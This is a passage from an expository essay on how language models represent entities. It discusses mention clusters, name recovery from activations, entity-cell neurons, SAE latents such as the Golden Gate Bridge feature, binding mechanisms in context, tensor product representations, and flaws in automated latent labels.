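The mention's own centroid therefore has an average advantage of 2d/n. With 20 mentions per entity, roughly the average in this dataset, the advantage is 2 in 20 dimensions and about 410 in 4,096. Its standard deviation grows only with the square root of d, from about 2.8 in 20 dimensions to 40 in 4,096. In 20 dimensions, at least one of the thousands of other centroids will nearly always be closer. In 4,096 dimensions, the mention's own centroid has an advantage of about ten standard deviations, even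 though the vectors contain no information.

Reducing the dimensions only partly removes this effect. On ambiguous names, random vectors still score 0.67 in 20 dimensions, probably because only a few entities compete for each name, so 0.67 is the baseline for the models' scores of 0.8 to 0.9. Over the whole dataset, FastText and GPT-2 both score 0.85 in 20 dimensions, so a high overall score mostly reflects names that are easy to tell apart.

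Linear discriminant analysis uses the entity labels to choose its directions, so the result shows that a 20-dimensional part of the activation is enough to separate thousands of entities, but not that the network treats that part as a unit. Twenty dimensions are also too few for each entity to have its own. If this part of the activation is a vehicle, each entity corresponds to a place within it, much as Tuesday is a place on the weekday circle.

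Sakata and colleagues also tested whether Llama-2 13B can use this information. They asked it whether "X" refers to, for example, San Diego or San Francisco, and inserted the activation from a mention of one of the two cities at the position of "X". The wrong option was always the entity whose activations were most similar to those of the right one. With activations from early layers, the model chose correctly about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did slightly better on entities with cleaner clusters, though the correlation was only 0.18.

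This is evidence that activations carry information about which entity a name stands for, and that later layers can use some of it. It is weaker evidence of reference to individuals, because mentions of the same thing could cluster even if activations recorded only its properties. For example, one Georgia is a country and the other is a state, and nearby words usually reveal how Oxford University differs from Oxford. The measure also can't detect a confusion unless both entities are in the dataset. Sakata and colleagues point out that a model could confuse Barack Obama with Michelle Obama, and this would go unnoticed if she weren't in the dataset.

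### Recovering a name from one activation

A cluster is a relation among many activations. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, looked instead at how much a single activation contains. They took the activation at the last token of a name and fed it back into the same model as if it were an input token, together with a vector that acts as an instruction to write out the name. They trained one such vector for each layer and left the model unchanged. Their tokeniser splits "Mandelbrot" into "Mand", "el", "bro" and "t", so the activation at "t" has to supply the other three pieces.

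Given only the activation, the best models exactly reproduced up to 65% of the names in a collection of news stories. As a control, Morand and colleagues trained new instruction vectors to recover random sequences of three tokens, which succeeded only 9% of the time, so the method doesn't just recover whatever tokens came before. When the model could also see the original sentence, it reproduced 93% of the names and at most 19% of the random sequences. In that case it could copy the name from the sentence, so the activation only had to help it find the right words.

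Whether a name could be recovered from a single activation depended more on how often it occurs in the Pile, a large collection of training text, than on how many tokens it has. For frequent names, a middle-layer activation at the last token was usually enough to recover the whole name, almost as if it were one word in the vocabulary, but for rare names it often wasn't. A single vector has room for rare names too, since Morand and colleagues could train artificial vectors from which the model would produce almost any name. But packing a rare name into its last token brings little benefit when attention can go back to the earlier ones. The vehicle for a rare entity may therefore be spread over several token positions, in which case even the whole activation at one position is too small a unit.

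The errors give some evidence of what these activations contain. Some are scrambled spellings, such as "GLIS" for "IGLS". Others name a similar person. For Roberto Mancini the model wrote "Carlo Mazzone", another figure in Italian football, and for Kim Pan Keun it wrote "Lee Dong-kook", another South Korean footballer. In these cases the activation seems to carry the nationality and the sport but not which person it is. For "Rangoon" the model wrote "Yangon", another name for the same city, which Morand and colleagues had to count as a failure because the words don't match. This mistake would be strange if the activation encoded only the spelling, but it is a single example, and names for the same city also appear in similar contexts.

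The activations that are best for recovering an entity's name can be worse for recovering facts about the entity. Morand and colleagues found that averaging the activations over all the tokens of a name made the name easier to recover, but made it harder to get from a landmark to its country. They tested the link to countries with a linear map trained on 50 landmarks, which gave the right country 74% of the time when applied to the ordinary last-token activations. An experimenter who chose between the two kinds of activation by how well they reproduce names would therefore pick the one that is worse for identifying a landmark's country.

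The instruction vector also works on tokens that aren't part of a name. In the phrase "The City of Lights iconic landmark", Phi-2's middle layers gave "Paris, the City of Light" at "Lights", and the last layer gave "Eiffel Tower" at "landmark". The phrase contains neither "Paris" nor "Eiffel", so the model must have supplied them from what it had learned. The Eiffel Tower result is harder to interpret, because the last layer is close to predicting the next word and "the Eiffel Tower" would be a natural continuation.

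Recovering a name from a state is a weak test of whether the state is about the entity named, because a pulse in the telegraph cable of the octopus thought experiment would also pass. We still need to show that the state functions as a name inside the network by causing it to retrieve the right facts about the entity.

### Entity cells

Yona and colleagues come closest to showing this, and for single neurons. They searched seven models for "entity cells", neurons that respond to one entity and give access to what the model knows about it. The neuron for Obama in Qwen2.5-7B is one of these. For each of 200 popular entities, they used prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded the activity a of every MLP neuron at the last token of the name. They standardised each value:

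z = (a − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the neuron's mean and standard deviation over 399 generic prompts. The stability score of a neuron for an entity is then:

S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

Both quantities are calculated over the prompts about that entity. A neuron with an average z of 10 and a standard deviation of 1 scores 100. With a standard deviation of 5 it would score 20, because its response would depend too much on which attribute the prompt asks about. The top-scoring neuron in the network becomes the candidate. The search covered all 28 layers of Qwen2.5-7B, and 99% of the candidates were in layers 0 to 5.

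The score compares an entity with generic prompts, not with other entities, so a neuron that responded to every president could score well for Obama. Yona and colleagues check for this by suppressing the neuron and testing recall of other entities too. When they multiplied the activity of Obama's neuron by −3, their measure of recall fell from 1 to 0.12 for Obama but only to 0.996 for Trump. For 131 of the 200 entities, suppression caused a substantial loss specific to that entity without disrupting the model in general. Places passed this test more often than people (56 of 82 against 26 of 48). The neurons for Abraham Lincoln and Trump passed, but those for George Washington and George W. Bush didn't.

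Multiplying a neuron's activation by −3 is a stronger intervention than setting it to zero, because it reverses the neuron's usual output and triples its strength. The test therefore shows that recall is sensitive to the direction the neuron writes along, but a model might still recall correctly if the neuron were only switched off.

In the second test, the reverse of the first, Yona and colleagues replaced the name in a question with a placeholder, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and tried to restore the missing person by turning up one neuron at "X". They counted a success if the first token of a correct answer was among the model's five most likely next tokens. They used the 109 questions, out of 262, that the model got right by this standard when the name was present. The success rate was 63.3% with the right neuron turned up, and 1.8% both with a different entity's neuron turned up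 and with no particular neuron turned up. Turning up five neurons instead of one helped with only one more entity.

Several features of the procedure make 63.3% look better than it would otherwise. Before turning up the neuron, Yona and colleagues set the whole activation at "X" to an average over many entities. The neuron therefore doesn't build a representation of Obama from nothing. It supplies what distinguishes him from an average entity. They also tuned the strength for each entity, choosing the best of nine settings:

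new activity = m + α(v − m), with α between 1 and 200

In this formula, m is the neuron's average activity across entities and v is its usual activity for the entity in question. At α = 200, the neuron's activity is two hundred times as far from average as the entity's name would move it, which wouldn't happen in normal use. The test also uses only two questions per entity, so it falls well short of Yetman's standard that a representation should support behaviour across the situations where the thing represented matters.

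Even so, the control with the wrong neuron shows that the effect doesn't come from disturbing the model or from making "X" look like the name of someone famous, since another entity's neuron should do either equally well. The facts needn't be in the neuron. The neuron writes one fixed vector at varying strength, and later layers turn that vector into the name of a spouse or a birthplace. This is similar to how a name prompts a reader to recall what they already know about the person.

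### Whether a cell picks out one thing

If an entity cell is about the entity, different names for that entity should lead to the same cell. When Yona and colleagues repeated the search with misspelled and rephrased versions of "Barack Obama", most led to the same neuron. "FBI" and the bureau's full name also shared a neuron, as did the names for Paris in several languages and scripts. This is better evidence against mere word recognition than the clusters provide, because the Chinese and English names for Paris have no letters in common. But in Qwen2.5-7B they show this for only those three entities.

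In their full list of cells, Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid have the same top neuron, as do Japan and the Empire of Japan, and Troy and Helen of Troy. The names in each pair end in the same word, but a neuron that responds to that word could explain only part of the pattern, because Mexico and New Mexico have different neurons. The neuron that Helen shares with Troy can't by itself refer to her. At most it narrows the candidates, and something else in the activation has to distinguish the woman from the city.

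The results also differ greatly between models. In the version of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned to follow instructions, 190 of the 200 entities kept exactly the same neuron, so the cells survive further training. In Qwen3-8B the causal evidence is weaker, and in other families it is weaker still:

| Model | Cells that pass the suppression test (of 200) | Of those, cells that pass the injection test |
|---|---|---|
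| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |

Both this study and the study of clusters include Mistral-7B. Its activations separate ambiguous names about as well as those of any model that Sakata and colleagues tested, with a best score of 0.89. Yet only five entities have a neuron that passes both of Yona and colleagues' tests. So a network can distinguish entities well in its whole activations without having a separate neuron for each one. Perhaps Mistral represents entities with directions that combine several neurons, which a search over single neurons would miss.

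Morand and colleagues' results support this too. They switched off one MLP or attention module at a time, and only those in the first layer made much difference to the final activation at a name. They conclude that a model builds up its representation of an entity gradually, with no single place where it is complete. This doesn't quite contradict the findings in Qwen2.5-7B, because Morand and colleagues studied other models and measured how similar the resulting activations were. Two activations could be similar overall but differ along the one direction that recall depends on.

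### Grandmother cells

The term "entity cell" alludes to an older dispute about brains. According to the review *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin proposed in the 1960s that a brain might have cells that respond to a single familiar person, such as a grandmother. Jerzy Konorski had a similar idea at about the same time. The idea was hard to test until researchers could record single neurons using electrodes that doctors had implanted in the brains of people with epilepsy.

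Some of these recordings look like what Lettvin described. *An extension of the localist representation theory*, which argues that grandmother cells exist, cites a neuron that responded to pictures of Saddam Hussein and to his written and spoken name, but to nothing else in the experiment. Another neuron responded to the actress Halle Berry even when she was masked as Catwoman. These responses, like one neuron's responses to "Paris" in several scripts, suggest that the cells don't depend on one particular image or word.

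Other recordings resemble the case of Helen and Troy. The best-known neuron of this kind responded to pictures of Jennifer Aniston, but it also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*, and didn't respond to pictures of Aniston with Brad Pitt. A neuron for Oprah Winfrey also responded, though more weakly, to Whoopi Goldberg. In *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, only 86 of the 314 neurons that responded to exactly one picture also responded to the written name. Rodrigo Quian Quiroga, who led many of the recordings, doesn't think these neurons are grandmother cells as Lettvin originally conceived them, according to a report quoted in *The Value of Failure in Science*.

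Part of the difficulty is that a patient sees a limited number of pictures, so a neuron that seems to respond only to Aniston might also respond to hundreds of people whose pictures the patient never saw. Researchers who study a language model can run it on as much text as they like and record every neuron. They can also suppress one neuron and test what the model still recalls. But they still have to choose the right comparisons. Yona and colleagues' list of 200 entities includes few close associates, and the shared neurons were found among those few.

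### The Golden Gate Bridge latent

SAE latents offer another way to look for individuals. In May 2024, Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* reported that one latent in its largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. The researchers tested it on the first sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in languages including Chinese, Russian and Greek, and in every case it was the most active latent on average. It also responded to photographs of the bridge, although they had trained the SAE only on text. When they held it at ten times its highest normal value, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. Anthropic then let the public try a version of the model with the latent turned up, called *Golden Gate Claude*.

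At its strongest, the latent responds almost only to the bridge. It responds more weakly to other San Francisco landmarks and to similar bridges and monuments elsewhere, and weak responses are much more common than strong ones. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a LessWrong post, uses Anthropic's own ratings to argue that the bridge is irrelevant to the median text that activates the latent, and compares the label to calling water "the drowning liquid". A commenter replied that strong responses matter more, because removing weak ones does less harm to the model's predictions. The Anthropic researchers also give strong responses more weight, but acknowledge that weak ones could mean several things, including that their label is slightly wrong.

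This matters because reference doesn't come in degrees. A word can't refer a little to the Golden Gate Bridge and a little to Alcatraz. A latent that responds strongly to the bridge, less to its neighbours and slightly to other monuments behaves more like a measure of resemblance to the bridge. It could still refer to the bridge if only its strong responses affected later layers. Turning it up to ten times its maximum can't settle this, since such values never occur in ordinary text. A latent for the *topic* of the bridge would presumably also make Claude talk about the bridge when turned up.

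The absence of a latent is also weak evidence that the model doesn't represent an entity. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them in their largest SAE. Whether something gets its own latent depends on how often it appears in the data and on how many latents the SAE has. They estimated that an SAE would need about a billion working latents to have one for something that appears once in a billion tokens. San Francisco had one latent in their smallest SAE and eleven in the largest, so the number of latents that represent the city depends on the SAE.

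They also point out that a model could specify an entity by combining latents, such as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" for New York City. But this combination picks out New York City only because the city fits the description. If New York City became the state capital and Buffalo grew large enough, the combination would pick out Buffalo instead, whereas a name would still refer to New York City.

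### Latents for whether a model knows an entity

Some latents respond to particular names and not to others, yet aren't about any one entity. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Gemma 2 2B and 9B about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They looked for SAE latents that were active on most known entities and few unknown ones, or the reverse, across all four types.

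In Gemma 2 2B, one latent responds to "Michael Jordan", "LeBron James", "San Francisco" and "12 Angry Men". Another responds to "Michael Joordan", to the made-up player "Wilson Brown" and to "20 Angry Men". The first latent's responses to the other famous names show that its content is closer to "something I can recall facts about" than to Jordan in particular. If it had been tested only on "Michael Jordan" and misspellings of his name, it would have looked like a latent for Jordan.

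Ferrando and colleagues found these latents in the base version of Gemma and used them to steer the chat version. Adding the direction for unknown entities made the 2B chat model decline almost all of 100 questions, and in another example made it decline a question about a famous player. Adding the direction for known entities slightly reduced refusals and could make the model invent facts about Wilson Brown. These effects arise partly through the attention heads that fetch facts from a name's last token. Steering towards "unknown" reduced these heads' attention to the name, and steering towards "known" increased it.

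This suggests another reading of the suppression test for entity cells. Reversing Obama's neuron might make the model treat his name as unfamiliar, and so fail to recall facts about him, even if the neuron did not encode who he was. The injection test counts against this reading, because making "X" seem familiar would lead the model to produce *some* spouse, but not reliably the right one.

Recognising a name isn't the same as referring to its bearer. Luke's text message was about Peano even though his only substantive belief about Peano was false. So if the latent for unknown entities fires on the name of a real but obscure player, that shows that the model can't recall much about the player, not that its state for the name refers to nobody.

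## How a model keeps several entities apart within one text

Suppose a prompt reads "Ann has the pie, Tim has the jam. Who has the jam?" A model can't answer this from what it learned in training about Ann, Tim or jam, because the pairing exists only in this text. If the two names were swapped, the prompt would contain the same words but the answer would be different. So a stored representation of each person, like those researchers have looked for with famous names, would not be enough. The model has to record in its activations that Tim goes with the jam and Ann with the pie, which researchers call binding. "Tim" and "jam" are at different token positions, so the record may be a relation between two activations rather than something contained in either one.

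### Binding identifiers

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave LLaMA-30B, an early open model from Meta, prompts that place Alice in the French capital and Bob in the Thai one, without naming either city. They then asked which city each person lives in. They proposed that the model adds a tag, which they call a binding ID, to the activations of each person and the matching country:

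activation at the k-th name = f(name) + b(k)

activation at the k-th country = g(country) + c(k)

The vectors f and g depend on the particular name or country, while the tags b and c depend only on k, the number of the pair. When the question mentions Bob, the model retrieves Thailand, the country whose tag matches his.

The tags can't be observed directly, so Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between two of them. They subtracted the activation at the first country from the activation at the second and averaged the result over 500 samples. Because the countries varied, their contributions cancelled out, leaving c(2) − c(1). Adding this difference to the first country's activation and subtracting it from the second's should swap the tags without changing the countries.

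The exchange reduced the model's accuracy from at least 99% to 3% or less, because the model now placed Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Exchanging the tags on the names instead had the same effect. When Feng and Steinhardt exchanged both sets of tags at once, accuracy returned to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same length made almost no difference.

The recovery is the most informative of these results because it bears on Williams's requirement that later processing respond to the relation between activations. The model still answered correctly even though every tag had changed, so its output depended on whether the tags matched, not on which tag any one activation had.

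The tags also work outside the task they come from. When Feng and Steinhardt removed the tags from prompts with three people, accuracy fell to about chance. Adding tags taken from prompts about coloured shapes raised it to 71%, compared with 88% for tags from the original task. The tags also vary continuously. Blends of two tags worked as tags too, but the model confused two people when their tags were very similar. However, in one question-answering task the model bound things in another way, and most of the prompts in the study had only two or three pairs.

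### Position, bound word and pointer

After this work, the usual view was that models find the answer by position. To answer "Who has the jam?", the model would find that the jam is in the second clause and then retrieve the person from that clause. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested this view on texts with up to 20 clauses and found that models also use two other mechanisms.

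Their method copies the activation at the last token of one prompt into another. The original text is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", and the question is what Tim loves. The other text is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea", and the question is what Ann loves. The answer after copying depends on what the activation contained:

| What the copied activation carries | What it selects in the original text | Answer |
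|---|---|---|
| Position: the second clause | Joe's clause | jam |
| Bound word: "Ann" | the clause with Ann in it | ale |
| Pointer to the answer, "pie" | the word "pie" | pie |
| None of these | Tim's clause, as before | tea |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the mechanisms positional, lexical and reflexive. The model needs the reflexive one because information only flows forward through the text. In "Tim loves tea", the activation at "tea" can record that it goes with Tim, so the model can answer "What does Tim love?" by searching for a word marked with "Tim". But the activation at "Tim" can't be marked with "tea", which comes later, so this kind of search fails for "Who loves tea?" Instead, the activation at "tea" stores a pointer back to "Tim". The "tea" in the question gets this pointer from the earlier "tea" and passes it to the last token, which uses it to find "Tim".

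When Gemma 2 2B was given 20 clauses, position controlled the answer almost alone if it indicated a clause at the beginning or end of the list. For clauses in the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers. Many of the other answers came from clauses near the indicated one, so the model still tracked position approximately. The other mechanisms compensated. The pointer mattered most when the answer came first in its clause, the bound word when it came last, and both when it came in between. The pattern held in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. This explains why position alone had seemed sufficient in earlier studies, since a text with two or three pairs has little or no middle.

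To describe how the mechanisms combine, Gur-Arieh and colleagues give each clause i a score:

score(i) = w₁ × N(i; p, σ) + w₂ × [i = l] + w₃ × [i = r]

Here p, l and r are the clauses that the position, the bound word and the pointer indicate. N is a bell curve centred on p, and its width σ is larger in the middle of the list. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The researchers fitted the weights and the width to Gemma's behaviour, then compared the predicted probabilities with Gemma's on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The formula scored 0.95. A version that uses only the exact position scored 0.44, worse than the 0.50 for giving every clause the same probability.

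That comparison is somewhat unfair to position, because a theory that puts all the probability on one clause scores badly when the model picks the clause next to it. The bell curve without the other two terms scored between 0.69 and 0.84. The prompts were also designed so that the three mechanisms give different answers. In ordinary text they would all give the same answer, and when Gur-Arieh and colleagues made position agree with one of the others, the model reliably gave the answer they shared.

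The copied activation might contain the answer "pie" itself rather than a pointer to it. To check this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the second text so that Ann loves cod, a word that appears nowhere in the original. The model did not answer "cod" when they copied the activation from the last layer before it retrieves its answer, but it did when they copied the activation from one layer later. So the earlier activation could lead to "cod" only if the word was in the text, while the later one contained the answer itself.

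Blocking attention shows the route the information takes. In questions such as "Which box is the medicine in?", Gur-Arieh and colleagues prevented the last token from attending to "medicine" in layers 11 to 16, and accuracy fell from 98% to 37%. It fell to 8% when they also blocked the last token's attention to the token after "medicine", which holds a copy of some of the information. Blocking attention to that token alone lowered accuracy by only one percentage point. Accuracy was 6% when the last token was still blocked from "medicine" and could attend to the token after it, but that token could not itself attend to "medicine". Nearly everything the last token needs therefore comes through the word in the question.

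They then tested where the word in the question gets its information. For questions that depend on the pointer, blocking that word's attention to its earlier mention and the token after that mention in layers 8 to 12 reduced accuracy to 6%. For questions that can use the bound word, accuracy was still 86% when they blocked attention to the correct answer in every layer, and 90% when they blocked attention to all the people and objects in the text. These results fit the proposed mechanisms, in which the model has to retrieve a pointer from the text but can take the bound word from the question itself.

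Longer texts weaken the system. With 10,000 tokens of filler between the clauses, the bound word had less influence, and the model had almost no positional information about clauses in the first half of the list, except the first. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) supports the distinction between position and bound word with a different method. It finds a separate subspace for each in the vectors that attention compares.

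### What makes a network develop tags

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch to see when tags appear. Each input had two pairs and a query, as in "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the answer is "tall". The actual inputs used arbitrary tokens instead of words, and the pairings changed every time, so the networks couldn't memorise them.

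To test for tags, Li and Webb averaged the activations at the query over many prompts that asked about the first pair, and did the same for the second pair. They then took a new prompt, subtracted one average and added the other. If the network uses tags, it should now give the attribute of the other entity. They calculated the averages from half of the entities and tested on the other half, so the averages couldn't contain anything specific to the entities in the test. (The network itself could have met those entities in training.)

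The answer switched in 100% of cases when any token could be an entity or an attribute, and in 44% when each token had appeared in only one of these roles during training. It switched in 23% of cases with a vocabulary of five tokens and in close to 100% with larger vocabularies. Li and Webb conclude that varied training data leads networks to develop tags by making shortcuts less useful.

A related task shows that correct answers are weak evidence of a symbolic mechanism. The network was given three tokens in the pattern ABA or ABB and had to continue a new sequence with the same pattern. When each token had played only one role in training, the network got nearly all ordinary test prompts right, but swapping the averages for A and B almost never switched its answer. It had learned which tokens go in which role, and it failed when Li and Webb reversed the roles.

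The type of network mattered much less. A plain MLP with no attention also switched its answer in 100% of cases on the binding task. This network receives the whole input as one long vector, so it has no separate activations for "Bob" and "tall" to relate to each other. Binding therefore doesn't have to be a relation between activations at different positions. It is unknown how the MLP binds entities to their attributes. Li and Webb's networks are also far smaller and more specialised than a language model.

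### Several entities in one vector

Language models sometimes have to fit several entities into one activation too. The full stop after "Ann saw Tim." is the earliest position at which a model has seen the whole sentence, and later layers can use the activation there as a summary. Such a summary can't be a plain sum of word vectors. Suppose the vector for Ann is (1, 2) and the vector for Tim is (3, 1), and leave out "saw", which contributes the same amount either way. Then:

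Ann + Tim = (1, 2) + (3, 1) = (4, 3)

Tim + Ann = (3, 1) + (1, 2) = (4, 3)

The sum doesn't show who saw whom, and adding tags doesn't help. If the subject's tag is (5, 0) and the object's is (0, 5), both sentences still give (9, 8), because the sum doesn't depend on which word each tag was added to. Feng and Steinhardt's tags avoid this problem only because each name has its own activation, which keeps the tags separate.

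Multiplication solves the problem. In a tensor product representation, which the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky introduced in the 1980s, each word is a filler and each place in the sentence's structure is a role. To combine a filler with a role, one multiplies every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector, which gives a small table. Let the subject role be (1, 1) and the object role (1, −1). For "Ann saw Tim", the tables are:

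Ann as subject: columns (1, 2) and (1, 2)

Tim as object: columns (3, 1) and (−3, −1)

Total: columns (4, 3) and (−2, 1)

For "Tim saw Ann", the total has columns (4, 3) and (2, −1). The first column is the plain sum again and is the same for both sentences, but the second has the opposite sign. To find the subject, one takes the average of the two columns. This gives (1, 2), or Ann, for the first sentence and (3, 1), or Tim, for the second. In general, the proposal is that an activation h has the form

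h = W(f₁⊗r₁ + f₂⊗r₂ + …) + b

where f is a filler, r is a role, ⊗ is the multiplication just described, and W and b convert the table into a vector of the right length.

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, fitted this formula to activations at the full stop of sentences such as "the actor will see the chef". The formula explained more than 60% of the variance in three language models, and more than 90% in models built to summarise a text in one vector. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, used a fitted formula to edit activations in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. Given "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the vector for "polite" describing the object and added the vector for "polite" describing the subject. The model then responded as if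 "polite" had described the economists. Across 31 types of edit in arithmetic, logic, code and language, the model gave the intended response 90% of the time on average.

McCoy and colleagues also tried editing only the activations of the words they were changing. This worked almost as well as the full edit for replacing one word with another, but much worse for moving a word to a different role. So information about a word's identity seems to be mostly at that word's own position, while information about the structure seems to be spread over many positions.

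McCoy and colleagues also tested a simpler theory that could explain some of these results. The model might have one direction for "Ann as subject" and an unrelated one for "Ann as object", in which case a plain sum of directions would be enough. They left some combinations, such as "scientist" as a subject, out when they fitted the formula, then checked whether it could predict activations for sentences that contained them. If the directions were unrelated, the formula could match the missing words to their roles only by chance, which is one time in six with three missing combinations. It did much better than this in almost every case, though not for arithmetic in GPT-OSS. This is evidence about how the models arrange what they have learned. It doesn't show how they would handle a word in a role that is new to them, because they had seen such combinations in training.

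Zhang and McCoy apply the account to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They hold that an SAE latent can be one filler bound to one role, such as "actor as subject", so a latent that looks like a single concept has two components. To support this, they calculated SAE weights directly from the fitted formula, with one latent for each combination of word and role. These SAEs reconstructed the activations nearly as well as trained ones, explaining 96% of the variance on average. Their latents distinguished sentences with the right combination from those without it at least 94% of the time.

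This shows that the formula is sufficient to produce a working SAE for these sentences. It is weaker evidence about the latents of ordinary SAEs, because all the sentences had the same structure and Zhang and McCoy chose combinations of word and role as the standard for a good latent. If they are right about larger SAEs, a latent that seemed to represent Obama might respond to him only in one role. The part that represents him would then be a filler vector shared by several latents, and an SAE has no unit for that vector.

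### What a binding tag refers to

A binding tag doesn't refer to the entity it goes with. The same tag can go with Alice in one text and a coloured square in another. Li and Webb also compared prompts that had the same words and pairings but gave the two pairs in the opposite order. The attention heads that carry the tag produced similar outputs for whichever entity was in the first pair, and different outputs for the same entity when it moved to the second pair.

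This suggests that a tag represents a place in the text, but the place isn't a token position. When Feng and Steinhardt changed the model's position information so that the two names appeared to have swapped places, its answers hardly changed. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) concludes that the relevant information is order, so Tim would be the second person however far his name is from the start of the text.

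*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026), a later paper by the same researchers, studied texts that give several facts about each person, such as where Sean was born and where he lives now. In Llama 3 8B, the activation at each city contained two numbers, one for the person and one for the relation, which together gave the city's position in a grid. When the researchers moved a city's activation across the grid, the model was most likely to answer with that city when the activation was in the correct cell. When they changed the order of the facts about the second and third people, the relations' numbers still mostly followed the order in which the text had first introduced the relations. Relations with similar meanings, such as "works as" and "serves as", also had similar numbers, so the numbers carry some information about meaning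 as well as order.

Tags for order meet Harding's three conditions. They carry information about the order of the pairs, the model uses that information, and it can be wrong, as when Gemma picks a neighbouring clause in the middle of a long list. But representing Tim as second is different from referring to him or to a place, because someone else may be second in the next text. A tag is more like the variable x in logic, which stands for nothing in particular but shows that several statements are about the same thing. Dai and colleagues similarly compare tags to the variables in discourse representation theory, a linguistic theory in which a reader introduces a variable for each new thing in a text and attaches facts to it. Such a variable works equally well if Ann is fictional, so successful binding is no evidence that the model refers to a real person.

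The pointer in Gur-Arieh and colleagues' experiments is closer to reference because it picks out one particular thing, but that thing is a word in the prompt rather than what the word stands for. The pointer to "cod" retrieved nothing when the text didn't contain the word, although the model could produce "cod" once it had retrieved it.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues used a different name for every person in a text, so their experiments can't distinguish tracking a person from tracking a name. A text about two people called Ann could, because the bound word would be the same for both and the model would need something else to keep the facts about them apart. If the model succeeded, researchers could check whether a later "she" or "the younger Ann" carried the tag of the right woman.

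## Putting the content into words: labels for parts and descriptions of whole activations

Researchers can correctly identify a vehicle and still misdescribe its content. Language models label most latents, because a typical SAE has tens of thousands, too many for people to examine. Other methods have a model describe the whole activation in sentences, without dividing it into parts.

### How a latent gets its label

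OpenAI researchers introduced the usual labelling procedure in 2023 for neurons in GPT-2, and others soon applied it to SAEs. As Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt explain in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), a language model reads passages in which a latent is active and writes a short description of what they have in common. To score the description, a model uses it to predict how active the latent will be at each token of new passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

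Suppose a latent has an activation of 8 on "coffee" and 0 on "river" and "chair". Given the label "coffee", the model predicts 10, 0 and 0. The correlation between the predicted and actual activations is 1, because correlation ignores scale. If the test also includes "coffin", where the latent's activation is 8 but the model predicts 0, the correlation drops to 0.58. The label was already wrong in the first test, but that test didn't include any other word that activates the latent.

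The OpenAI researchers acknowledged this limitation. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, cite their warning that the score can't distinguish a label for what a unit does from one for something correlated with it. The score also leaves out the latent's effect on the output.

### Coffee, coffins and cups of poison

The coffin example comes from work by Ronge and colleagues on public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, one for each of its 32 layers. Each SAE had about 32,000 latents, labelled by OpenAI's o4-mini. They first looked for a counterpart to Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge latent, with a clear meaning and an ordinary activation pattern, and chose latent 9463 in layer 18, labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms". It responded to "coffee" and "espresso", and to coffee words in German and Japanese, but not to "portafilter" or "crema". When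 they increased its activation, the model's continuation of "My favorite drink is" changed from a margarita to coffee. Up to this point, they had reproduced Anthropic's results in a different model.

Other latents fitted their labels less well:

| Label (shortened) | What Ronge and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| References to coffee (layer 29) | Also fires on "coffin" |
| The word "Morocco" and related concepts | Also fires on "morsel" and "morals" |
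| Exposure to hazards or influential experiences | Also fires on the exposure of a photograph |
| Drinks, particularly wine and coffee | Fires after "cup of", even in "cup of poison", but not on "coffee" alone |
| Discussions of climate change | Fires on more than 96% of all tokens |

The layer 29 latent seems to respond to the letters "coff". Ronge and colleagues reduced its activation and gave the model a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The unaltered model continued with "coffin", and the altered one with "casket". So the altered model still mentioned the object, but used a word that doesn't begin with those letters.

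The labels also distinguished poorly between similar latents. Layer 18 has five latents with labels about coffee. For each label, Ronge and colleagues wrote ten terms that should fit it best, such as "WiFi" for cafés and coffee culture, or "Pinot Noir" for wine and coffee. They then rescaled the activations so that strong and weak latents were comparable. The latent with the matching label responded most strongly to its list in only two of the five cases. Across layers, they found more than 150 latents with "coffee" in the label. Three of these, in layers 6, 19 and 29, had the same label, "references to coffee", but responded to different words in the same passage and had different effects when turned up.

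Steering also gave surprising results. At low strength, a latent labelled as being about tennis changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and the answer became tennis only at twice that strength. A latent for pigeons changed the model's example of a bird from a hummingbird to an American robin.

Ronge and colleagues picked their cases to show what can go wrong, so the study doesn't estimate how often labels fail. The soccer result is weak evidence, because they show only one completion for each strength, and any small disturbance might change which sport comes first. Some of the failures may also be due to o4-mini, since a better labeller might have written the accurate label "the letters *coff*". The three latents with identical labels may have different roles. An early layer might recognise the word in the prompt, while a late one helps to choose the next word. "References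 to coffee" could describe what all three have in common but leave out what distinguishes them.

### What a latent reads and what it writes

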